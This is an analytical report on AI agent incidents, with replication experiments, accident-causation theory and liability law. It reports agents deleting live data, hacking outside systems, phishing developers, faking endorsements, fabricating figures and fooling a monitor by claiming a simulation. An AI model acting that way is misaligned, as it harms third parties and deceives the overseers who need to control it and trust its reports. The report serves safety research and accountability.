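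The developers in the survey hadn't built the systems in the incidents, so the result shows that developers and workers tend to want different things, but not that a particular company designed the fault. The rule also assigns blame based on what developers want, regardless of how carefully they work. Cursor's developers and PocketOS presumably both wanted an agent that leaves live databases alone, so the rule would clear Cursor however poor its guardrails were. The rule has no category for deployers either. A law firm that filed invented cases without checking them would get none of the blame if developers had preferred an imaginative tool. In engineering, the field closest to the three cases here, developers' share was only 45%.

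### Access, rules and reassurance

Excessive access is the most common feature of the everyday incidents, which supports the negligence explanation. Wrong targets and unchecked authority account for 44 of the 72 harmful cases. Wang and colleagues recommend least privilege to guard against both, which would mean keeping credentials for live systems in an account the agent can't use. They also suggest requiring human approval for payments and destructive commands.

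But an agent's access explains the extent of the damage better than it explains why the agent made the mistake. Abdelwahab explains the mistake much as Newport does, writing that a "next word predictor machine" will do what such machines do. He adds that a person who notices a mistake stops and asks for help, while an agent tends to keep going. The design explanation fits PocketOS, where an agent acted directly on a wrong guess, better than it fits the 700 agents that converged on one company. Still, Railway's main fix was to delay deletions, which protects its customers without changing anyone's agent loop.

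Incidents in which an agent breaks a rule are less common than the famous cases suggest. Labellers attributed only seven of the 72 harmful incidents to an agent disregarding an explicit instruction. That is probably an undercount, since each incident gets only one label, but in many of the others there may have been no relevant rule to break. Even where there is a rule, it can't be the only protection. Crane concluded that system prompts are "advisory, not enforcing", and that the systems an agent connects to must enforce the rules.

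A deployer's blame for relying on such rules depends partly on what the vendor promised. Replit's slogan and Cursor's guardrails both gave customers reason to think someone else had dealt with the danger. In a post about the PocketOS deletion, Abdelwahab makes a similar promise about Railway's own connection for agents, saying its fixed set of tools makes it "not possible for an agent to go rogue". A fixed set of tools rules out some mistakes, but an agent could still use a permitted tool on the wrong project.

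ICAEW describes a photographer and graphic designer in Greece who asked Google's Antigravity agent to help sort his files in December 2025 and reportedly lost the entire contents of a hard drive. He accepted part of the blame for trusting the agent so much, though Google was in a far better position to know what it might do.

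## What happens when the model, the harness or the surroundings are changed

Nobody can rerun the deletion of PocketOS's data with a different model or a weaker access token, so claims about what would have prevented it are judgments. Experimenters can build a similar situation many times, change one thing and count how often harm follows. Wang and colleagues removed the hazards that incident reports blame, and tried different models and harnesses. OpenAI repeated its ExploitGym hacking test with the harness and system prompt from a commercial product. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave seven models the same kind of hacking exercise for another purpose, and its *Incident Report* (2026) describes what some of them did on the open internet.

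| What varied | What stayed the same | Result | Researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hazard | Model, harness and task | GPT-5.6-luna did harm in 18% of sessions with the hazard and 0.2% without it | Wang and colleagues |
| A warning about the hazard | Model, harness, task and hazard | Harm fell from 85–98% of sessions to 1 in 40 for one model and at most 62% for the others | Wang and colleagues |
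| A line telling agents about a message board | Model, harness and task | 11 of 35 agents without a key posted; none did without the line | Wang and colleagues |
| The model | Harness and 63 rebuilt incidents | Claude Sonnet 5.5 did harm in 12% of sessions, five other models in 15–35% | Wang and colleagues |
| The model | Type of exercise and internet access, though some prompts were faulty | Unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs of Claude Mythos 5, 1 of 35 runs of GPT-5.6 Sol and none of 44 runs of five other models | AISI |
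| The harness and its system prompt | Model and ten rebuilt incidents | Almost no difference | Wang and colleagues |
| The harness and its system prompt | Hacking tasks | Attempts to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold | OpenAI |

### Removing the hazard

Wang and colleagues' system, ROGUE-AI, simulates each incident with and without the hazard blamed in the incident report. When a session ends, ordinary code inspects the simulated files, accounts and mail to determine whether harm occurred, so the result doesn't depend on what the agent says it did. The team built 108 replications, covering 96 incidents.

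In the replication of the Replit deletion, a user asks the agent to fix a broken search function during a code freeze. The project's tests reset a table in the live database, so an agent that runs them to check its fix deletes 1,206 records. In the control version, the tests use a temporary database.

Five models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek went through each version, usually three times. For GPT-5.6-luna, one of the two OpenAI models, the harm rate with the hazard minus the rate without it was

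τ = 64/357 − 1/549 ≈ 17.9% − 0.2% = 17.7 percentage points

The other four models did harm in 19% to 33% of sessions with the hazard and in about 1% or fewer of the controls. These averages include 60 replications in which an attacker was trying to exploit the agent, most of which wouldn't count as runaway incidents. In the 48 replications without an attacker, the five models did harm in 20% to 31% of sessions with the hazard.

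The difference between 18% and 0.2% can't show that the surroundings matter far more than the model, because Wang and colleagues designed the controls so that no agent could cause the harm. They checked this by running deliberately reckless agents, which were supposed to cause harm in the incident version and none in the control. A temporary database holds no live records, so even the worst model would score zero there. Keeping the live database and replacing the model with a program that refuses every task would also give a score of zero.

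The comparison does establish that the hazard described in a report is often enough to make current models misbehave. In the replication of the Medicare breach, the five models used a login saved in the browser to enter a restricted part of the portal in 14 of 15 sessions, and in none of the 30 controls. An OpenAI agent was responsible for the real breach, but models from four companies behaved in much the same way in the replication. However, using a saved login is milder than the hacking techniques that researchers described to the New York Times.

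Results are harder to interpret when an incident does not recur. In a simulated cloud service, no model repeated the deletion by Amazon's Kiro, even after the researchers adjusted the replication and tried older models. But the news reports gave the harmful command and little of what led up to it, so the researchers had to guess the rest. Their failure to reproduce the deletion is therefore very weak support for Amazon's claim that AI's involvement was a coincidence.

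### Telling the agent about the hazard

For each model, Wang and colleagues picked 7 to 11 replications in which it had usually done harm. To find out why agents took the harmful step, they changed one thing at a time and reran the sessions.

| Change | Share of sessions with harm, across the models |
|---|---|
| None | 85–98% |
| A neutral note after each tool result | 83–98% |
| A note giving the fact but not its consequence | 58–82% |
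| A note giving the hazard and its consequence | 1 of 40 sessions for Claude Sonnet 4.6, at most 62% for the others |
| The rule restated in the user's message | 67–80% |
| A safe way to do the task, available but not mentioned | 67–100% |
| The safe way named in the task | 17–60% |

The neutral note was as long as the full warning but had almost no effect, so the warning's content must have helped, not the interruption. In the Replit replication, the full warning was that the tests delete the live database.

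Many of these agents seem not to have realised what their action would do. In 64 of 164 harmful sessions with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, a tool result had already shown the hazard, but the agent never mentioned it before acting. In the attack on Hugging Face, by contrast, many agents acknowledged that they were going outside their task.

Not every failure was due to missing information. The researchers went back to the harmful step in 208 sessions and let the same model choose again after changing one thing it had read. In 22 of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's 49 harmful sessions, the model kept choosing the harmful step whatever they changed, even when they added a warning immediately before the choice. Gemini 3.5 Flash did so in 15 of 49, and GPT-5.6-luna in none of 34. One model may therefore delete a file because it lacks information, while another may do so because it disregards the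 information it has, and more information helps only in the first case.

A warning also has to come from somebody who knows about the hazard. Crane didn't know that PocketOS's token could delete storage, so he couldn't have written one. Railway could have, because its own software carried out the deletion.

Restating a rule helped much less than explaining the consequences. Rules also worked poorly when the team recreated the start of the Hugging Face attack. They ran 70 Claude Haiku 4.5 agents in separate containers. Half of the agents couldn't finish their task because their decryption key had supposedly been sent to another agent by mistake. One line of the configuration mentioned a shared message board. The first request for a key appeared 62 seconds after the first agent started, and 11 of the 35 agents without a key eventually posted a request.

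When the line listed a read-only server instead, no agent posted. This control is more informative than most because the board was still running and an agent that looked for it might have found it.

In another run, the prompt prohibited messaging other workers, and 39 of the 50 agents without a key posted anyway. The higher rate doesn't show that the rule backfired, because this run was larger and its prompt also contained a sentence about scoring, which may have added pressure.

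These results suggest that stuck agents will readily use a channel they have been told about, even without the training that OpenAI gave its internal research model. The test was easier than the real incident, though, because OpenAI's agents had to turn a package repository into a message board themselves, and asking a colleague for a missing key is fairly innocent. The requests also went unanswered, since none of the agents that held a key ever opened the board.

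### Changing the model

Wang and colleagues later ran a sixth model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, on 63 of the replications. It did harm in 12% of sessions, compared with 15% to 35% for the five earlier models on the same 63. The choice of model therefore seems to matter, but how much is unclear. The 95% confidence interval for Sonnet 5.5 runs from 9% to 18%, so the model may be no safer than the best of the others. The 63 also exclude 30 replications in which Anthropic's safety filter returned empty replies. Sonnet 5.5 had also built the replications, which might have helped it recognise their hazards.

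Averages also don't show which mistakes depend on the model. In replications of incidents where an agent had acted on the wrong file, database or amount, the five models did harm at similar rates, from 17% to 21%. In replications of incidents where an agent had broken an explicit rule, the two OpenAI models never did harm, while the other three did so in 23% to 30% of sessions. Only eight replications involved rule-breaking, but the difference is plausible, because training a model to respect a rule it has read is probably easier than training it to notice a danger nobody has mentioned.

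The Replit replication shows that models can behave very differently in identical surroundings. The five models wiped the live records in about half of their sessions overall, but GPT-5.6-luna never did so in 60 further attempts.

Differences between generations are larger still. None of the five main models did harm in 51 of the replications, but 23 of those incidents recurred when the team tried older or weaker models in the same surroundings. For example, Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, repeated a mistaken transfer of cryptocurrency worth $441,000. These results fit Anthropic's finding that its newer models did severe harm less often than Mythos 5 in a simulated hacking exercise.

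### AISI's 122 runs

The comparison most like the summer's break-ins happened on the real internet, and nobody had planned it as a test of misbehaviour. In July 2026, AISI was comparing a new cyber range, a simulated network for hacking exercises, with an older one. It had given the agents open internet access to download tools and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. On 28 July, its security staff noticed data leaving through an anonymity network. They stopped the runs within about an hour, and AISI then reviewed all 122 runs.

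AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and 2 by GPT-5.6 Sol. Comparing runs is fairer, because many of Mythos 5's actions were part of one long attempt to get malicious code into an open-source project. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned action in 9 of its 43 runs (21%) and Sol in 1 of its 35 (3%). AISI found none in the other 44 runs, which used five models it doesn't name.

Chance would produce a gap that large only about 2% of the time if the two named models were equally prone to this and the runs were independent. The runs weren't independent, because agents left accounts and instructions on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and later agents found and used them. OpenAI (2026) reports that Sol reused an access token that another company's agent, presumably Mythos 5, had left in public. Sol might have had a cleaner record if Mythos 5 had not been there first.

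The clean record of the five unnamed models is also limited evidence that they behave well. If AISI divided the 44 runs evenly, each model had about nine. A model that misbehaved in 21% of runs would have no incidents in nine runs about one time in eight. Some of the five may also not have been capable enough to attempt such elaborate misbehavior.

Willison found the attacks "entirely unsurprising", given the open internet access and disabled filters. Ciaran Martin, the first head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that the common failure in the summer's incidents was a lack of monitoring. These conditions explain why the agents could reach strangers and why AISI had nothing in place to stop them. In the worst case, people outside AISI spotted the malicious code and refused to accept it. The same conditions applied to the 112 uneventful runs, so they can't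 explain why the other ten were different.

In some runs, AISI accidentally gave the agent a faulty prompt that made the exercise seem impossible to solve within the permitted scope. AISI thinks that nearly impossible tasks push models towards more transgressive methods, as seems to have happened in ExploitGym. But it concludes that the faulty prompts don't fully explain the behaviour, because agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had the instructions they needed. The faulty prompts may still have made misbehaviour much more likely. To find out, AISI would have to compare runs of the same model with faulty and correct prompts.

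Even the correct prompts had gaps. According to OpenAI, the prompt identified the simulated networks that the agents could attack and ruled out several other systems, but it didn't specify how they could use the internet. AISI also hadn't told the agents to avoid social engineering, because it wasn't clear that models with alignment training needed to be told. In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) concludes from the published prompt that the models found loopholes in the rules rather than breaking them, and he compares them to a genie. A commenter on his post adds that the prompt included an instruction not to give up if the first approach failed.

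Schneier is probably right that the wording left a loophole. Still, most people would take a list of permitted targets to mean that everything else is off limits, and most of the runs stayed within the intended scope. Every model had the same loophole, but Mythos 5 used it far more often than the others.

It is less clear whether Mythos 5 understood what it was doing. The Record's *Anthropic AI agent faked identities, phished real developers* reports that a GitHub user exposed the malicious code, and the agent then rewrote the code's history and posted fake endorsements, timed to look independent. The agent was evidently trying to deceive the project's maintainers, but it may have thought they were part of the exercise. AISI says its evidence on this is mixed.

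### Changing the harness

In OpenAI's test, replacing the plain research prompts with a commercial harness and system prompt could cut attempts to compromise outside infrastructure more than a hundredfold. OpenAI attributes this drop to the ChatGPT set-up in one passage of its report, and in another describes a similar drop with Codex, its coding product.

This comparison changed both the harness, which can block actions, and the system prompt, which can only encourage the model to stay within bounds. To separate their effects, OpenAI would need to test all four combinations of harness and prompt. If the prompt caused most of the effect, a research team could get nearly the same protection by adding a few sentences to its own prompt, but if the harness did, the team would be wrong to rely on those sentences. Lemieux and Abouzeid similarly call the result a bundle of changes in one context,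 which can't validate any single technique.

The figure is also a best case, and OpenAI gives neither the original rate nor the number of runs. Even so, such a large reduction from a new prompt and harness is hard to explain if training gives models a fixed tendency to attack other systems. Training could still produce a tendency that some settings bring out and others suppress. Models may behave better in the commercial set-up partly because their safety training took place in similar conditions. If so, the tendency could return in other settings.

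Wang and colleagues found almost no effect when they changed the harness. They ran GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Anthropic's coding product, Claude Code, on ten replications of destructive actions, and compared the results with those from their own simple loop. Sol did harm in 3 of 30 sessions in both Codex and the simple loop. Sonnet 4.6 did harm in 3 of 30 sessions in Claude Code and 4 of 30 in the simple loop.

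Nearly all of this harm came from one replication, in which the user's files were in cloud storage and the computer held only empty placeholders. The agent copied the placeholders to a new folder and then deleted the originals. Both models did this every time, in both harnesses.

The two results may be compatible. An agent that is about to attack a stranger's server can usually tell that this is out of bounds, so a prompt about staying within bounds gives it a reason to stop. The same prompt doesn't help when the agent thinks it is tidying up files. But the comparison of products was too small to settle the matter. Nine of the ten replications produced almost no harm in either harness, so there was little for a better harness to prevent.

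The researchers also ran both products unattended, with approval prompts switched off. Approval may be the most useful thing a harness can add. In another set of replications, a simulated user had to confirm actions and approved only those the task called for, and none of the five models did any harm in its 27 sessions. This counts against Newport's view that a language model in a loop will misbehave whoever runs it, at least if the loop includes approval. But a real user might get bored or approve something without reading it, which the simulated user never did. Confirmation can also stop a model from finishing its work. GPT-5.6-luna finished only 7 of its 27 tasks with confirmation, against 94 of 234 without any safeguard, although the two sets of tasks were different and the other models didn't have this problem.

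How well a safeguard works can also depend on the model. When the safeguard consisted mainly of instructions to the model or labels on untrusted text, GPT-5.6-luna did no harm in 39 sessions, while Gemini 3.5 Flash did harm in 11 of 39.

### Why blame can't be divided into percentages

With all these harm rates available, it would be natural to ask what percentage of a runaway incident is due to the model and what percentage to its surroundings. The question has no answer when harm needs both a hazard and a model that fails to avoid it. The replications of rule-breaking give a simple example:

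| | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | GPT-5.6-luna |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard present | 30% of sessions with harm | 0% |
| Hazard removed | 0% | 0% |

If a company runs DeepSeek-V4-Flash with the hazard present, either removing the hazard or switching to GPT-5.6-luna would prevent all of the harm. The surroundings and the model therefore each seem to be 100% responsible. These shares add up to 200% because both changes prevent the same harm.

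A formula makes the overlap clearer. If h is the chance that an agent meets a hazard, m the chance that the model then takes the harmful step, and c the chance that the harness catches it, then

P(harm) = h × m × (1 − c)

Setting h or m to zero, or c to one, removes all the harm. Halving h or m halves the harm, whatever the other values are. Because the harm is a product, it can't be split into separate shares for the hazard, the model and the harness.

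Wang and colleagues report that differences between replications explain 75% of the variance in harm rates, differences between root causes 18%, and differences between models only 2%. They conclude that whether an incident repeats depends mostly on its environment and task. That fits their data, but the percentages aren't shares of blame, because they depend on which models and situations the researchers chose.

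The table shows how much the choice can matter. If its four cells count equally, the hazard accounts for a third of the variance, the model for another third, and the combination of the two for the rest. If the experiment had instead included nine models like DeepSeek-V4-Flash and one like GPT-5.6-luna, the hazard would account for about 82% of the variance and the model for only 9%, even though the hazard would be no more dangerous and neither model would have changed.

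Wang and colleagues compared five current models in 108 very different situations, which tends to make the measured effect of the situation large and that of the model small. The measured effect of the model would probably have been larger if they had included Llama-3.1-8B, which made mistakes that the current models avoided.

It still makes sense to ask how much harm a particular change would prevent in a particular set-up. In the Replit replication, separating the test database from the live one would have prevented a great deal of harm across the five models taken together, but none with GPT-5.6-luna, which never wiped the records. A company using that model might see no benefit from separate databases until it switched models.

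## How accident research separates cause from blame

Decades ago, people who study plane crashes and reactor accidents stopped assuming that an accident has one main cause and that whoever supplied it is to blame. The choice between "design" and "negligence" rests on that assumption. The engineer Nancy Leveson writes, "Blame is not an engineering concept" (*A Systems-Theoretic Approach to Safety in Software-Intensive Systems*). An investigator may want to assign blame or to prevent the next accident, and Leveson thinks those who want to assign blame often stop investigating as soon as they find someone suitable.

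Investigators can always find an earlier event behind an accident. In 1995 an American Airlines jet crashed near Cali, Colombia, after a pilot typed R into the flight computer to select a radio beacon called Rozo. In the computer, R stood for a beacon near Bogotá, and the plane turned towards mountains. Leveson's *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* lists seven explanations for that keystroke, each complete by itself, including a skipped check, the airline's training, a chart that labelled Rozo as R when the computer did not, and the lack of an international standard.

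Negligence and design can both explain the same incident, because a company chooses a design with more or less care. They are competing explanations only if careful operators would have had the accident anyway.

### Systems that fail whatever the operators do

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed his theory of normal accidents after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. In *Accidents, Normal*, he explains that four things went wrong there, and the staff could easily have handled any one of them on its own. Together they produced readings that were correct but misleading. The operators followed their training, which made things worse, and over half the core melted.

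Perrow classifies systems by how complex and how tightly coupled they are. In a complex system, parts affect each other in ways that nobody planned and operators can't readily see. In a tightly coupled system, a failure spreads quickly because there is no slack and no time to step in. A dam is tightly coupled but simple, so its failures are easy to understand even when nobody can stop them. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since one lecturer can stand in for another. A system that is both complex and tightly coupled will eventually have a "system accident", in which small failures combine in a way nobody anticipated. Perrow calls such accidents "normal" because they are built into the system, although they may be rare.

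The loss of PocketOS's data fits this description fairly well. The agent had a problem with its credentials, an unrelated file contained an access token, the token allowed actions its owner didn't know about, and the cloud provider, Railway, carried out deletions immediately if a program requested them. None of these alone would have destroyed the data, but together they let the agent delete it in nine seconds. Perrow's theory predicts more accidents like this wherever agents can reach many connected services, even if customers become more careful. For systems that could cause a catastrophe, he recommends abandoning them, scaling them back or redesigning them with looser coupling. Losing car rental bookings is not serious enough to justify abandoning a system, but the 48-hour delay that Railway now puts on every deletion loosens the coupling.

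If Perrow is right about agents, the fault lies with the people who decided to build the system and approved it, because in a pure system accident nobody operating it did anything seriously wrong. Newport's argument would then count against every company that runs an unattended agent with broad access, however closely it watches the agent.

But Perrow supports the design explanation less than he might seem to. He thinks system accidents are far less common than preventable ones, in which a single part fails. He concluded that the Challenger, Bhopal, Chernobyl and *Exxon Valdez* disasters were not system accidents, because designers, managers and workers all made large mistakes. By that standard the attack on Hugging Face wasn't one either, since OpenAI's staff had already noticed agents misusing the package repository three times.

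Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) argue in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that Perrow is too pessimistic because the only engineering remedy he considers is redundancy, which adds complexity. At the Fermi reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of metal installed as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. But engineers can also make a system safer by simplifying it or loosening its coupling. Air traffic control is safe largely because it divides the sky into sectors and keeps aircraft well apart.

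Removing access that an agent doesn't need simplifies the system, while adding a second model to monitor the first is closer to redundancy. Anthropic's monitor illustrates the weakness of redundancy because it accepted Mythos 5's talk of a simulation, so the same mistake got past both models.

### Holes that line up

The psychologist James Reason expects people to make errors even in the best organisations, so after an accident he asks why the defences failed. In *Human error*, Reason (2000) describes each defence as a slice of Swiss cheese, and an accident happens when the holes in many slices briefly line up. Some holes are active failures, which are unsafe acts by people in direct contact with the system. Others come from latent conditions, which designers and managers created earlier and which may do no harm for years. Reason compares active failures to mosquitoes, which people can swat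 one at a time, and latent conditions to the swamps where they breed.

Most of the gaps that let Claude Mythos 5 publish a malicious package on PyPI existed before it acted. The model had an open internet connection, limits were missing from its prompt, and it was running without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its products. Lemieux and Abouzeid add that PyPI, which blocks some disposable email providers, had not blocked the one the model used to register.

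Under Reason's model of accidents, the same circumstances will provoke similar errors whoever is involved. Consistent with this, three other Claude models attacked outsiders in exercises with the same faults. Reason would recommend fixing the exercises before worrying about any one model. However, Claude Opus 5 refused to continue from the same transcript, so a model's training can also be a layer of defence.

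A simple calculation shows what happens when a company removes layers. Suppose that each of four independent layers misses one attempt in ten. An attempt then gets through all four with probability

0.1^4 = 1/10,000

If only one layer is left, the probability is one in ten.

Agents also differ from the hazards Reason had in mind, because they can search for holes. If an agent made a thousand independent attempts against all four layers, the probability of at least one success would be 1 − 0.9999^1000, or about 9.5%, which is nearly as high as for one attempt against a single layer. An agent that learns from its failed attempts would probably do better.

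### Accidents in which nothing breaks

Leveson designed her theory for accidents in which every part works as intended. She describes a chemical reactor in England whose computer was programmed to sound an alarm and leave all the controls unchanged if a fault occurred. A gearbox warning arrived just after catalyst was added, when the computer had only started to increase the flow of cooling water. The computer therefore kept the flow low, and the reactor overheated and released its contents into the air.

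In her view, accidents happen when nothing adequately enforces a constraint that safety depends on. An investigator should identify the constraint and ask why the controls at each level, from the machine to managers and regulators, failed to enforce it.

In the case of Summer Yue's inbox, the constraint was that the agent must not delete email without permission. Only a sentence in the agent's history enforced it, and compaction could remove that sentence. Leveson's theory predicts similar losses wherever a limit exists only as text for the model to read. The remedy under this theory is to have ordinary software refuse deletions until the user confirms them, and to provide a stop button that works regardless of what the model writes.

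Yue's own explanation, a "rookie mistake", traces the cause no further than the person. Leveson says investigators often stop there because it is hard to trace causes back "through" a person, and because they prefer a root cause that is familiar and politically acceptable. "User error" would have been acceptable to Amazon because it faults the user rather than the software.

After any accident, an investigator can describe some control as inadequate, so the theory is more useful for deciding what to examine than for choosing between rival explanations.

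### How warnings come to look normal

The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger and later worked for the board that investigated the 2003 loss of Columbia. NASA's engineers had known for years about the damaged seals that destroyed Challenger and the falling foam that destroyed Columbia. In *System Effects*, Vaughan explains why they kept approving launches. Some warnings were mixed, because a flight with damage might be followed by one with little or none, suggesting that the problem was solved. Others were weak, because the circumstances seemed too unusual to recur. Eventually the damage became so routine that the engineers took it as a sign the shuttle was working as expected. Vaughan calls this the normalisation of deviance.

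She also describes "structural secrecy", in which an organisation's layers keep overseers from seeing how serious a problem is, even though nobody is concealing anything. This fits OpenAI's decision to restart its hacking tests in July, which its leaders made without knowing what their staff had learned about the message board.

It is less clear that OpenAI had normalised anything. The failed escape attempts after the repair were the kind of mixed signal that reassured NASA, but Lemieux and Abouzeid point out that one episode can't show repeated acceptance. Also, only about seven weeks passed between the agents' first note and the outage, whereas NASA had years of warnings.

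Vaughan's account predicts that replacing the people who made a bad decision will not prevent the next one. After Challenger, NASA's responsible managers moved to other jobs or retired early, and the agency rewrote many of its procedures, but 17 years later it lost Columbia in much the same way. One unchanged condition was that the safety offices got their money from the activities they oversaw. In OpenAI's case, her approach would mean checking whether the people who can stop an evaluation depend on the team that wants it finished.

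### Who acted and why

Lemieux and Abouzeid, two researchers at Georgetown University, applied these theories and several from criminology to 18 incidents in a study published in November 2026. They rated their confidence that an agent had done something separately from their confidence in the explanation of why. Their table of evidence groups the incidents into 16 entries:

| Confidence | That an agent did it | In the explanation of why |
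|---|---|---|
| High | 13 | 1 |
| High for some incidents, medium for others | 1 | 0 |
| Medium | 1 | 7 |
| Low | 1 | 8 |

The only explanation rated highly came from economic experiments on how agents set prices. Anthropic's incidents show why the rating for what happened can differ from the rating for why it happened. Nobody doubted that Claude models had broken into the companies' systems, but Anthropic changed its explanation within six weeks.

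Lemieux and Abouzeid found that the OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI incidents all began when an agent's permitted route to a goal was blocked and it found another. This resembles what the sociologist Robert Merton called innovation in 1938, when he argued that people substitute their own methods if society stresses a goal more than the legitimate ways of reaching it. In one of the smaller cases, an OpenAI model couldn't get the county earnings figures it had to find by normal means, so it used somebody's leaked access key. When that failed too, it made up nine values and claimed to have copied them from a chart.

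Lemieux and Abouzeid rate the blocked goal as only a "partial" fit. A task that no model has solved may still be possible, and some of AISI's agents misbehaved even with correct instructions. A blocked agent may also find a fairly harmless alternative. In a constructed scenario, Claude Opus 4.5 could not escalate a safety concern, so it gave an employee the evidence to raise it.

The larger problem is that the study includes only incidents that somebody noticed and disclosed, with no comparison cases in which agents behaved well. Finding an obstacle in 17 of the 18 incidents would mean little if obstacles were just as common in ordinary runs, and most long tasks probably do contain one. Perrow similarly complains that investigators blame the conditions they find after an industrial accident, but nobody examines the plants that had the same conditions and no accident. Lemieux and Abouzeid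 accept that their study can't establish causes, and suggest comparing solved and unsolved tasks under identical safeguards.

### The death in Tempe

People may blame the person closest to an accident even when investigators look for causes well beyond that person. On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's sensors first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, according to Transport Topics' *NTSB Slams Uber Self-Driving Car Unit’s Safety Culture*, but the software kept changing its classification of her. The operator in the driver's seat, who was supposed to take over in an emergency, had been looking at a phone.

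The US National Transportation Safety Board named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system as the probable cause of the crash. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against complacency only as contributing factors, along with Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk and Arizona's insufficient oversight. Yet the board's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, called the actions of both the operator and the software "symptoms of a deeper problem", Uber's ineffective safety culture. A commentator on the website Visual Expert found the ranking surprising, since the board agreed that people become less vigilant when they monitor automated vehicles, even for fairly short periods.

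The legal outcome was more one-sided. Prosecutors found no basis in 2019 for criminal charges against Uber, which had reportedly settled with Herzberg's family soon after the crash (FreightWaves' *Uber’s “inadequate safety culture” contributed to fatal crash*). In 2020 prosecutors charged the operator with negligent homicide. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation.

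The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls the operator's position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In an automated system, the nearest human may absorb the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it. Perrow suggests a motive for allowing this. If a company can blame its operators, it only has to replace or retrain them instead of making a thorough overhaul. The operator in Tempe was still at fault for looking at a phone, but had no say in how Uber designed the car.

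Similarly, a company could ask users who supervise agents to approve hundreds of actions a day and then blame whoever approved the wrong one.

### Assigning duties to points of control

One objection to system accounts is that they can spread responsibility so widely that nobody bears it, which political theorists call the problem of many hands. Prosecutors can't bring charges against a safety culture, and each company involved can point to a failure in someone else's safeguards.

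Reason's approach still allows for blame. He wants a "just culture", in which people agree on the line between blameless and blameworthy acts, because staff who expect punishment for honest errors won't report them. He cites a finding that some 90% of quality lapses in aircraft maintenance were blameless. Examining the whole system can also identify powerful people whom a narrower account would miss. In *History As Cause* (2003), the Columbia Accident Investigation Board told the White House and Congress to recognise the role of their own decisions in the accident.

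Lemieux and Abouzeid assign a duty to whoever controls each point where someone could prevent harm. They borrow three roles from criminology: a handler restrains the potential offender, a place manager controls the setting, and a guardian protects the target. In the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI was the handler but wasn't monitoring the agents' reasoning. It was also the place manager and had let the repository reach the internet. Hugging Face was the guardian, and its security system detected the attack but failed to alert the on-call team. Under this scheme, the model has no duties because it controls none of these conditions, so the developer is responsible for making it safer.

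This is a good reply to the worry that nobody will be responsible, but being able to prevent harm doesn't always create a duty to do so. PyPI could have blocked one more email provider, but it would be odd to make a free public service responsible for containing Anthropic's tests. Lemieux and Abouzeid accept this and say the duties they propose concern prevention and don't settle blame or legal liability.

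Separating cause from blame may also help investigators learn more. US law bars NTSB accident reports from being used as evidence in lawsuits for damages. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a voluntary, anonymised database of AI incidents, modelled on NASA's aviation reporting system, with compulsory disclosure for severe cases.

Assigning duties also requires knowing who holds each position. In February 2026, an agent running on OpenClaw published a blog post attacking a software maintainer who had rejected its code. The person who should have been supervising it was anonymous and came forward only later.

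## What each explanation implies for law and regulation

Even when it is clear which company ran an agent, courts and lawmakers have to decide what the company owes the people the agent harmed. If runaway incidents come from carelessness, making careless companies pay for the harm should prevent most of them. If careful companies have them too, because of the agent loop or what the models learned in training, making only careless companies pay leaves many victims uncompensated and gives companies little reason to run fewer agents.

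### Strict liability and negligence compared

Under negligence, a company pays for harm only if it took less than reasonable care, while under strict liability it pays for the harm its activity causes however careful it was. Courts have long applied strict liability to blasting with explosives, so a demolition company pays for a neighbour's cracked walls even if it made no mistakes.

Suppose the company in the invented example of a $100 million break-in is testing its agents' hacking ability. It buys a $1 million monitor that cuts the chance of a break-in from 5% to 1%. An agent still escapes through an unknown flaw, the monitor misses it, and a hospital group loses $100 million.

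| | Negligence | Strict liability |
|---|---|---|
| What the hospitals must prove | The company took too little care, and this caused the loss | The company's agent caused the loss |
| Who pays for this accident | The hospitals | The company |
| Company's expected cost per test without the monitor | $5 million | $5 million |
| Company's expected cost per test with the monitor | $1 million | $2 million |

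Under both rules the company has a reason to buy the monitor, but its decision to run the test at all can depend on the rule. Suppose the test is worth $1.5 million to the company and nothing to anyone else. The monitor and the remaining risk together cost $2 million, so the test does more harm than good. Under negligence the company runs it anyway, because outsiders bear the remaining $1 million of risk. Under strict liability the company would bear the full $2 million, so it cancels the test. The economist Steven Shavell showed in 1980 that both rules give people a reason to take care, but strict liability also gives them a reason to do less of a dangerous activity.

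Strict liability can also deter useful tests. OpenAI says its hacking tests help it choose safeguards, and much of that benefit goes to other people. If the test in the example were worth another $1 million to the public, it would be worth running, but a strictly liable company would still cancel it.

The rules also differ in how much a victim has to find out. A court can check whether a company had a monitor, but it can't easily tell whether its engineers chose good rewards during training. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns for tighter control of AI, argues that proving negligence is an "impossible burden" when only a few companies have access to the evidence. Strict liability gives a company a reason to take even precautions that outsiders can't check. That matters most if the model-tendency explanation is right, because companies would then make the relevant choices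 during training.

American courts apply strict liability to only some risky activities. Under the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of the law, an activity is "abnormally dangerous" if it creates a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and if it isn't in common use. The first condition is close to what Newport and the negligence camp disagree about. If a careful company can run agents safely, this kind of strict liability doesn't apply. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Hawthorne raises the same issue, asking whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care can't eliminate the risk.

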